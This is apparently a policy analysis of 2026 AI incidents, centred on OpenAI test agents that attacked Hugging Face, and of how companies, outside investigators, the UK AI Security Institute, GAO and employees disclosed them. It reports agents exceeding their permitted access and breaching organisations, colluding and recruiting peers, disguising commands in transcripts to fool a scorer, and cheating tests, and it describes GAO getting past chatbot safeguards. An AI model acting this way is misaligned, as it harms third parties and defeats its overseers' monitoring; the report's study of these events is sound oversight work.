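Other developers also had incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations in tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributed the breaches to wrongly configured tests. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. Around 19 September, after a press report, Google confirmed one from a test in May. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported incidents months after they happened.

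The table also includes a later OpenAI incident, from 20 September, in which a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Told those affected | Made public | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first breach of its internet boundary | 26 May | Late May (one team) | Unknown | By 26 August | Up to 13 weeks |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 21 July | 10 days from the start |
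| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | Within about 20 minutes | Unknown | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

The unknown cells matter more than the totals. A gap of three or four months could mean that a company withheld its finding, or that it reviewed old logs after hearing about Hugging Face and found something it had missed. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which fits the second explanation but does not establish it. The difference matters because concealment and poor monitoring call for different remedies.

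In August, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI (question 13) how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. In his September follow-up, Casar listed this among the questions OpenAI had not answered.

When a contractor runs a test, the developer's escalation rules help only if the contractor notices the problem and reports it to the developer. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that independent testers had traced three breaches to a single testing vendor, but did not specify whether these were the three that Anthropic disclosed.

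### How OpenAI managed the disclosure

OpenAI's first statement was headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Readers could not tell from the headline that one company had broken into the other. In a quotation at the end of the statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets selected defenders use its models' hacking abilities, and invited readers to apply for it.

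A joint statement is useful because the two companies could see the whole attack only by comparing records. But a victim that accepts help from the company responsible has less reason to criticize it. Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI but still published its own evidence, in a post-mortem that contains code and records from its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably more technical than the report OpenAI published four weeks later. The post-mortem was not especially critical of OpenAI. Adrien Carreira, who worked on it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

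Publishing in stages let OpenAI warn other companies quickly. OpenAI labelled its July findings preliminary and added dated updates to the original page that month, so readers could see what had changed. But the order of publication was convenient for OpenAI. It described the technical feat first and gave the full account of the missed warnings 36 days later, after the initial news coverage and after the House Democrats had written their questions. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since reconstructing two months of internal alerts takes longer than confirming that an attack happened. But responders had opened a security incident on 5 July, and OpenAI could have said so in its first statement.

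OpenAI presented the next stage of its disclosure in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, a late addition to the programme. Willison found the video short, dense and well worth watching, but had to turn it into a written timeline himself. A talk suits security specialists, who can judge the technical claims, but is less useful to a legislator's staff, who need a document they can search and quote.

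The written report of 26 August was also incomplete. Forlini noted that it contained no code and omitted the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. The report quoted a note from May in which an agent asked others for a missing file, but by Forlini's account it left out the more chilling messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. The summary published with it quoted more messages and fragments of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI chose the excerpts. Some show agents declining to join in, but they cannot show how common such refusals were. OpenAI also withheld the name of one affected service, calling it "Organization 1".

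Outside experts lent the account some credibility. OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its main findings, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour over a limited period. METR and Redwood published their own report. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which can allow a company to claim legal privilege over what the experts find. "Independent review" can therefore refer to very different arrangements, and an official who reads the phrase would benefit from asking who set the scope and who may publish the findings.

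Each major disclosure also included a list of remedies. The first statement listed five, and the plan of action in the August report is about seven pages long. The remedies are useful to other developers, and it would be odd to describe a dangerous failure without describing the repair. But they also draw attention to what the company says it will do, which is harder to check than what has already happened.

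OpenAI claimed, for example, that its current monitoring of its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the same summary, OpenAI said it had used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor adjusted in this way should catch the incident it was adjusted on, so the later breach, in September, is better evidence of how well it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitor flagged that breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

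### Reasons for withholding, and the critics' reply

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything at once. The agents had found unknown flaws in software that other companies also use, and a detailed account would have shown attackers how to exploit them before JFrog could fix them. The logs also contain stolen credentials and other people's private data. Hugging Face had the same worry about its own logs, and was glad it had analysed them with a model on its own computers, so that the credentials stayed there. Anything a company publishes about its mistakes can also be used against it in court. And early findings can be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the motive was.

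These reasons have limits. Once a supplier patches a flaw, secrecy protects fewer people. A company can remove credentials and private data from logs, though doing so reliably across thousands of long transcripts would take a lot of work. A company may also keep quiet because it fears lawsuits, but that fear is no reason for the public to accept its silence.

Critics mostly argued that OpenAI was withholding information that its better reasons for secrecy did not cover. Casar complained in September that the company had not released the logs, though it had a reasonable defence for withholding them. Several of his other requests are harder to refuse on security grounds. He asked how many times models had reached the internet without permission, whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the attack, and what instructions and scoring incentives it had given the agents. A count of past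 incidents would not help an attacker much, and the prompt probably would not either, because ExploitGym comes with standard templates that companies can use unchanged.

In Tech Policy Press on 30 July, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that voluntary disclosure, however good, cannot replace public accountability. He called for compulsory incident reports and independent safety assessments. He also thought the public needed to know what happened after Hugging Face defeated the attack and before OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI's August report answered much of that question, describing agents that moved on to the company's own network. But Casar pointed out that METR and Redwood had no access to events after 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that period.

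The critics' case became stronger in September. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks. That makes OpenAI's silence more damaging than the delay in July, when the company could at least say it hadn't known. The silence is also harder to justify by pointing to stolen data or unpatched flaws, because the posts were already on a public website.

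### Rules written after the attack

OpenAI has since changed both parts of the process. Inside the company, it is adding to its incident plan a procedure for misbehaving models, with severity-based triggers and clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run or notify affected parties. Severe alerts now go to responders at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

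If this rule had been in force on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, the staff on call would have had to stop the test. They knew the alert was genuine but judged that the test could continue. The new rule removes some of that discretion, though a person or software still has to rate the alert's severity.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a run. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that a new control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It also reported that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. The company had restarted its hacking tests within two days of the July alert. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement covering models from training to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls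 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), which covered OpenAI's August announcements, reported that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

Disclosure to the public has its own rules, which OpenAI announced on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether it warrants disclosure. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* described three tracks:

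| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a large investigation, for instance because third parties may need to be told | None |

OpenAI published six reports with the framework and warned that these individual cases could not show how often such behaviour occurs. The company described them as observations from the previous six months, but the Indian Express dated one to October 2025. In that case, a model being tested could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. OpenAI either noticed the event months later or described the period loosely.

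The framework would have covered the wiki, and it may have worked as intended for the incident on 20 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) described OpenAI's report on that incident, which the company had published by 25 September, within the six-day target. OpenAI intends to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

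The framework is still voluntary, and it depends on an employee recognizing that something is worth flagging, which was the step that failed in May and June. Its deadlines are also weakest for the incidents in which outsiders have the most at stake. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own assessment, the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for large investigations. OpenAI has set no deadline for reporting incidents on that track, even when a model breaks into another organization's servers, whereas a model's cheating on an internal test could appear in a public report within six business days.

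## Findings by outside investigators and government testers

A company that investigates its own models decides what to examine and what to publish. In 2026, outsiders also produced evidence. OpenAI invited two research groups to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. The UK's AI Security Institute counted how often agents overstepped their limits in its own tests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested four popular chatbots without telling the companies that run them.

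### Investigation by invitation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over the next three weeks. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

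The description "brief" is accurate. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating cases like this one. According to the technology site The Decoder, a full investigation under the proposal would establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, look for the cause in their training, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

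OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones in the proposal, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies.

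### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking test. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most agents therefore took no part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

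The test helps explain why the agents were on the board. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs have no solution of the intended kind. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the software server where other agents were leaving messages. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers, but they then spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

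METR found a fairly elaborate division of labour among the agents. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others acted as recruiters, persuading agents that were low on computing budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might help the rest. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to pursue the point.

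The investigators also found deception, probably the finding most open to misquotation. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts (the records of what each agent did), so some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear signs of this. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique, and where agents explained themselves, they said they wanted to fool the scorer and did not mention fooling people. An official could fairly cite this as evidence that developers can't take transcripts on trust, but it is weaker evidence that the agents were plotting against OpenAI's staff.

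As evidence of how often this would happen again, the attack is closer to a single observation than to 700 separate tests. The 700 agents read one another's messages, so once one had found a way in, the others heard about it. They were also nearly all copies of two models, with about 95% from the research prototype and 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which dates the review covered

Of two letters to OpenAI, one gives the review period as 26 June to 13 July and the other as a single week. METR explains that OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, and Redwood Research (2026) gives the same dates at the top of its web version. But almost all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. They saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server and erased the earlier messages. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical step from the days between 26 June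 and 6 July.

The shorter period probably comes from the investigators themselves. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) described 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine the longer period, but they examined roughly that single week.

The difference matters because OpenAI's staff dealt with the alerts of 27 June and 5 July during the part of the period for which the investigators had almost no data. More data would not have helped much, since OpenAI's handling of the incident was off limits. The review therefore can neither support nor contradict OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

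### Access, and what the investigators could not rule out

Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, had a copy of the message board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. They also could not question the research prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated.

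The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way show what attackers did but contain little about agents that used the board without joining the attack. Because the investigators complained about these gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had touched the board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

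METR also checked how complete the new collection was. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small pieces missing, so METR estimated that they captured a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

More transcripts could not settle some doubts. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out more sophisticated fakery in the transcripts, since a successful fake might leave no trace. However, they expected that agents capable of it would also have left cruder attempts, and they found none.

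Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis, though nobody caught it doing so. It also made ordinary mistakes that were easier to spot. It missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and it described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but no person could have read the material in six days.

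### How independent the review was

OpenAI did not pay METR, although it supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators wrote on the cover that, apart from the gaps they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One such gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to the company had more than 100.

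METR discussed its independence in a footnote, writing that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and few companies' own reports are as frank. But any group that relied on companies to invite it in would have felt the same pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, works under a statute and can issue subpoenas, so it does not need the airline to invite it back.

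The two reports of 26 August also corroborate each other less than their joint appearance suggests. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI may simply have adopted their finding about the agents' motives where the two reports agree. METR and Redwood have not confirmed OpenAI's account of events that only it describes, such as those after 13 July.

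### The German website

Nine days after the reports appeared, the Nightingale Collective's researchers revealed the agents' posts on the German wiki. Some accounts put the number of posts at nearly 20,000. The researchers had no agreement with OpenAI and did not need one, because the posts were public.

The METR and Redwood review could hardly have led the public to this episode. Several people at OpenAI told the reviewers that the models had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May, and METR reported this in a footnote. But the agreement excluded the questions of whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern and whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. A legislator who read both August reports could reasonably have thought that the board on OpenAI's server was the one that mattered most.

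It isn't clear whether OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki during the investigators' visits. According to press reports, they had known for weeks by early September, so they may have learned of it before or after the last visit in mid-August. The review could have missed the episode even if OpenAI did not mislead the investigators. An invited investigator can work honestly and carefully on the questions agreed with the host and still leave the public with a false impression of how isolated an incident was.

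Researchers who work only from public material can count and read posts, but they cannot see the reasoning behind them or the instructions the agents had. To see those, they need the company's records, or help from someone with the power to demand them.

### The UK institute's July tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, all in 10 of the 122 test runs. The institute published its findings as an incident report on its own cyber testing, and within a week members of the House of Representatives cited them in a letter.

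A legislator's staff can easily use, or misuse, a short report with a clear count. Something went wrong in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, which overstates the failure rate because it counts some runs more than once. The sample is also small enough that, if the runs were independent, a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 14% would fit the result reasonably well.

The figure still has an advantage over anything in the METR and Redwood review, because it comes with the number of runs in which nothing happened. It can therefore support a rough estimate of how often agents misbehave under those conditions, which a study of one large incident cannot. The estimate may not hold under other conditions. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a clearer ban on internet access almost stopped the model from going outside its permitted targets. Whether an action counts as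 "unsanctioned" depends on what the testers had told the agents, so an official who quotes the 10 runs should also quote the instructions.

The July result also bears on whether the problem was limited to OpenAI. METR links to the institute's incident report when it notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This gives some support to the industry-wide questions that legislators began asking in August, and it came from an organisation with no product to defend.

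### Covert tests for Congress

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the GAO study as the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. As a minority member, she could not compel the companies to answer questions, but GAO could test their products without asking them. GAO released *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026, on 18 November.

In spring 2026, the investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which they chose using survey and web traffic data. According to MeriTalk, they randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving a planned attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours.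 GAO did not publish the prompts, the methods used to get past the safeguards, or which platform produced which result.

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK reported in *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* that one date proposed in the plans did not match any scheduled event and that some maps were inaccurate. The investigators left some instructions untested for safety. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and did not claim that an attack would succeed.

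All four companies said their products had improved since the spring, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be a sensible way to set priorities, but it offers little reassurance, because someone planning an attack in the United States could also pay for an account.

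The other replies were about the tests. Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, had tested the platforms at only one point in time, and could not compare platforms that had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed with all three points. Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had not tested people doing the same work without a chatbot, so it could not measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person could find anyway. GAO conceded that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet the summary page of its report states that the platforms put together existing information "within hours, rather than weeks or months", although GAO's tests did not measure how long the work would take without a chatbot.

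GAO's investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently distinguish among the three. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both points can be true, but OpenAI's makes it harder to accept Hassan's statement that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. GAO had also warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators were professionals.

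OpenAI and GAO also disagreed about what to count as a failure. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. GAO counted whether its investigators had the information they wanted by the end, and by that measure the safeguards failed on every platform. FedScoop reported that Kevin Walsh of GAO, in a video the agency produced, described one company's tally of refusals and harmless answers as "almost showing off their safeguards". GAO's measure is better for judging the danger from a patient attacker, who can keep trying, while OpenAI's is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which answers to fix. Neither shows how often a less skilled person would succeed.

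Four tests are enough to show that determined investigators could defeat each product's safeguards in spring 2026. A company that had claimed its safeguards would reliably stop such requests would have had to withdraw the claim. The tests cannot be used to rank the companies, though people will try to do so despite the random assignment and withheld names.

GAO made no recommendations, because it normally addresses them to government agencies and was examining private products. It said it would send the report to congressional committees. Hassan becomes chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027, and she said one of its first hearings would cover AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She also called for stronger safeguards before release and for companies to report illegal activity to the police.

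As chair, she will be better placed to demand answers, including about two of GAO's findings. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. The companies' internal records could probably settle both points.

### Comparing the outside evidence

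| | METR and Redwood | UK AI Security Institute, July tests | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The institute | GAO, at a senator's request |
| What they could see | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning | Its own test runs | What a customer sees |
| Size of the evidence | One incident, with about 700 attacking agents | 122 runs | One test on each of four platforms |
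| Obstacle to repeating it | OpenAI deactivated the main model | Needs access to the same models | GAO withheld the prompts |
| Time from events to publication | About six weeks | A few weeks at most | Six months or more |

GAO was the most independent from the companies but had the least access. It could establish that the safeguards had failed, but it could not look inside a company to find out why. METR and Redwood could read the agents' written reasoning, but only for the dates and questions OpenAI had accepted. Because OpenAI was free to refuse, they had to give up some independence to get access. With legal powers, they could have been more independent without necessarily losing access.

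Officials also need to consider who could check the work. Nobody outside OpenAI can or should rerun the Hugging Face attack, but another group could reanalyse the same transcripts if OpenAI allowed it. The investigators' doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol are a good reason to have someone repeat the analysis with a different company's model. The FTC has since taken an interest in METR, but regulators usually want records for their own purposes and would be unlikely to repeat the analysis.

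GAO's tests should be easier to repeat, since they need only a customer account and the prompts. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI had already tested GPT-6 Astra with the requests that produced the 325 responses, and reported more refusals and safer answers. GAO did not verify this. A newer model may also do better on old prompts but be just as easy to defeat with new ones.

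GAO has good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but a government laboratory could hold them securely, run them many times on each new model, and add the missing comparison with people without a chatbot. In the United States the natural candidate is CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre. Its independence came into question in November 2026, after a report that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

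Such a request may not have changed any test result. Officials at a testing centre routinely brief their superiors, and a White House that has to decide quickly about a dangerous model has a legitimate interest in early results. But informal reports may leave no document for a congressional committee to request later. Even if the centre is entirely independent of the companies, such reports would also make it harder to tell whether it had reached a judgement on technical grounds or had first learned which answer the White House preferred. Senate Democrats had already complained in August that the administration's standards for judging models were opaque.

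## Warnings from employees

An employee who helped run a safety evaluation may know how long the test was supposed to last, who wanted it finished sooner and whether anyone objected. System cards usually leave this out, and outside investigators may not find it either. Employees' accounts prompted questions from members of Congress in 2024 and 2026. But employees often can't show their evidence, and one of the most widely read warnings contained very little about testing.

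### What insiders can add

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models "went rogue". The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the story, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

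If this is right, it changes the explanation for the attack, which OpenAI blamed in August on weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. These emails had already reached the top of the company, so better escalation rules would not have helped. The remedy would have to limit what executives can do once they receive a warning.

The account is hard to check because the public has not seen the messages that the reporters saw. The employees spoke anonymously, so legislators do not know whom to question. The employees may also not know everything the executives did in response. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. His statement doesn't establish whether the exchange took place as described.

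Reporters who look for ignored warnings after a disaster will usually find some, because employees of large companies warn of many problems that never occur. To judge how badly the executives erred, an investigator would need to know how specific the emails were and how many similar ones the executives received.

### OpenAI in 2024

In 2024, OpenAI employees complained that the company had rushed its safety tests and that its employment agreements discouraged them from telling anyone.

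The second complaint became public first. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a claim to nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI, because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In May, OpenAI cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff. It also cancelled provisions, which it said it had never used, that let it take back vested equity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

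In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried the testing of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date. An OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" the tests into a week. A later Post article, carried by the Press Herald, said this undermined a safety pledge OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

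Whistleblowers also revealed in July that they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements illegally restricted staff who wanted to approach federal regulators. The SEC has a rule against impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it, so it had authority over the agreements, though probably not over a week of hurried testing.

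Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, then asked OpenAI how it would keep its public safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of GPT-4 Omni. That number does not show how long the experts had or whether OpenAI's own staff had asked for more time.

The day after that reply, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to ask what OpenAI had changed in its agreements, how often employees had asked to raise concerns with federal authorities, and whether the SEC was investigating. His staff had already asked the company twice in July for its past and current agreements and had not received them. Grassley could not subpoena them because his party was then in the minority in the Senate. OpenAI answered publicly that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The old agreements would have shown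 what employees had thought they were allowed to say during the testing.

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from witnesses including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. Saunders testified that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, a claim that OpenAI's security records could have confirmed or refuted. He also thought it plausible that someone would build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most work, in as little as three years.

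The employees got clear results on the exit agreements, probably because a departing employee can show a reporter the contract. They got much less on testing. In its public replies, OpenAI did not explain who had set the one-week schedule, whether anyone had formally objected, or what a longer test would have covered.

### Coxon and the employee quoted by Time

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in posts that drew more than 125 million views. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate how powerful its models were.

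Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what would happen as the pressure increased. But the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", which misstates how long he worked there and suggests that he had witnessed something in particular.

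A colleague's reply may be more useful to a legislator. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger works on making models behave as intended, so he ought to know whether a plan exists. An official could ask Anthropic what a plan would have to include and when it expects to have one.

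An employee's general opinion can still influence legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Coxon's resignation also became part of the debate over Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, which began a day after the posts. But in the passages of his letter that Business Standard quotes, Hawley complains about redactions in OpenAI's account and the company's decision to continue testing, and Coxon's warning is not evidence for either complaint.

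An anonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Time said that the Hugging Face attack seemed from outside like "a big warning shot", but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal quoted these words in the first question of his September letter and asked OpenAI to list and describe every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization.

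The quotation contains no dates or numbers, and "related" could cover anything from another break-in to a harmless message between agents. Blumenthal used it well, because he asked a question that OpenAI could answer from its records regardless of who the employee was. OpenAI later disclosed other incidents, which made the employee's statement more credible but did not establish that the list was complete.

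David Robinson, who also resigned, would be an even better person to ask about testing because he led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's products. MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that his essay on leaving was mainly about company culture. He wrote that OpenAI lurched from one launch to the next and could not take the care he thought necessary. A committee could ask him which launches he meant and what the published reports left out.

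The table separates what these people were in a position to observe from what they inferred or predicted.

| Who gave the warning | What they could observe | What they inferred or predicted | Records that could help check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, 2024 | Flaws in OpenAI's internal security | Artificial general intelligence within as little as three years | Security reviews and access logs |
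| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Their emails and the executives' replies | That monitoring was inadequate | The emails and monitoring records |
| Employee quoted by Time | Earlier incidents inside OpenAI | That they were related to the attack | Internal incident reports |
| Coxon | Models recognising tests; colleagues' fears | That competition will lead companies to cut corners | Test logs, for the first observation only |
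| Robinson | How OpenAI prepared its safety reports | That the culture cannot support enough care | Drafts, review dates and launch schedules |

### The October dismissals and confidentiality

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on its safety teams. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

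The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

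Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Blumenthal had already used one of Korbak's public posts on the subject as his source for calling GPT-6 Astra "less monitorable". This doesn't show that the post or the letter had anything to do with the dismissal.

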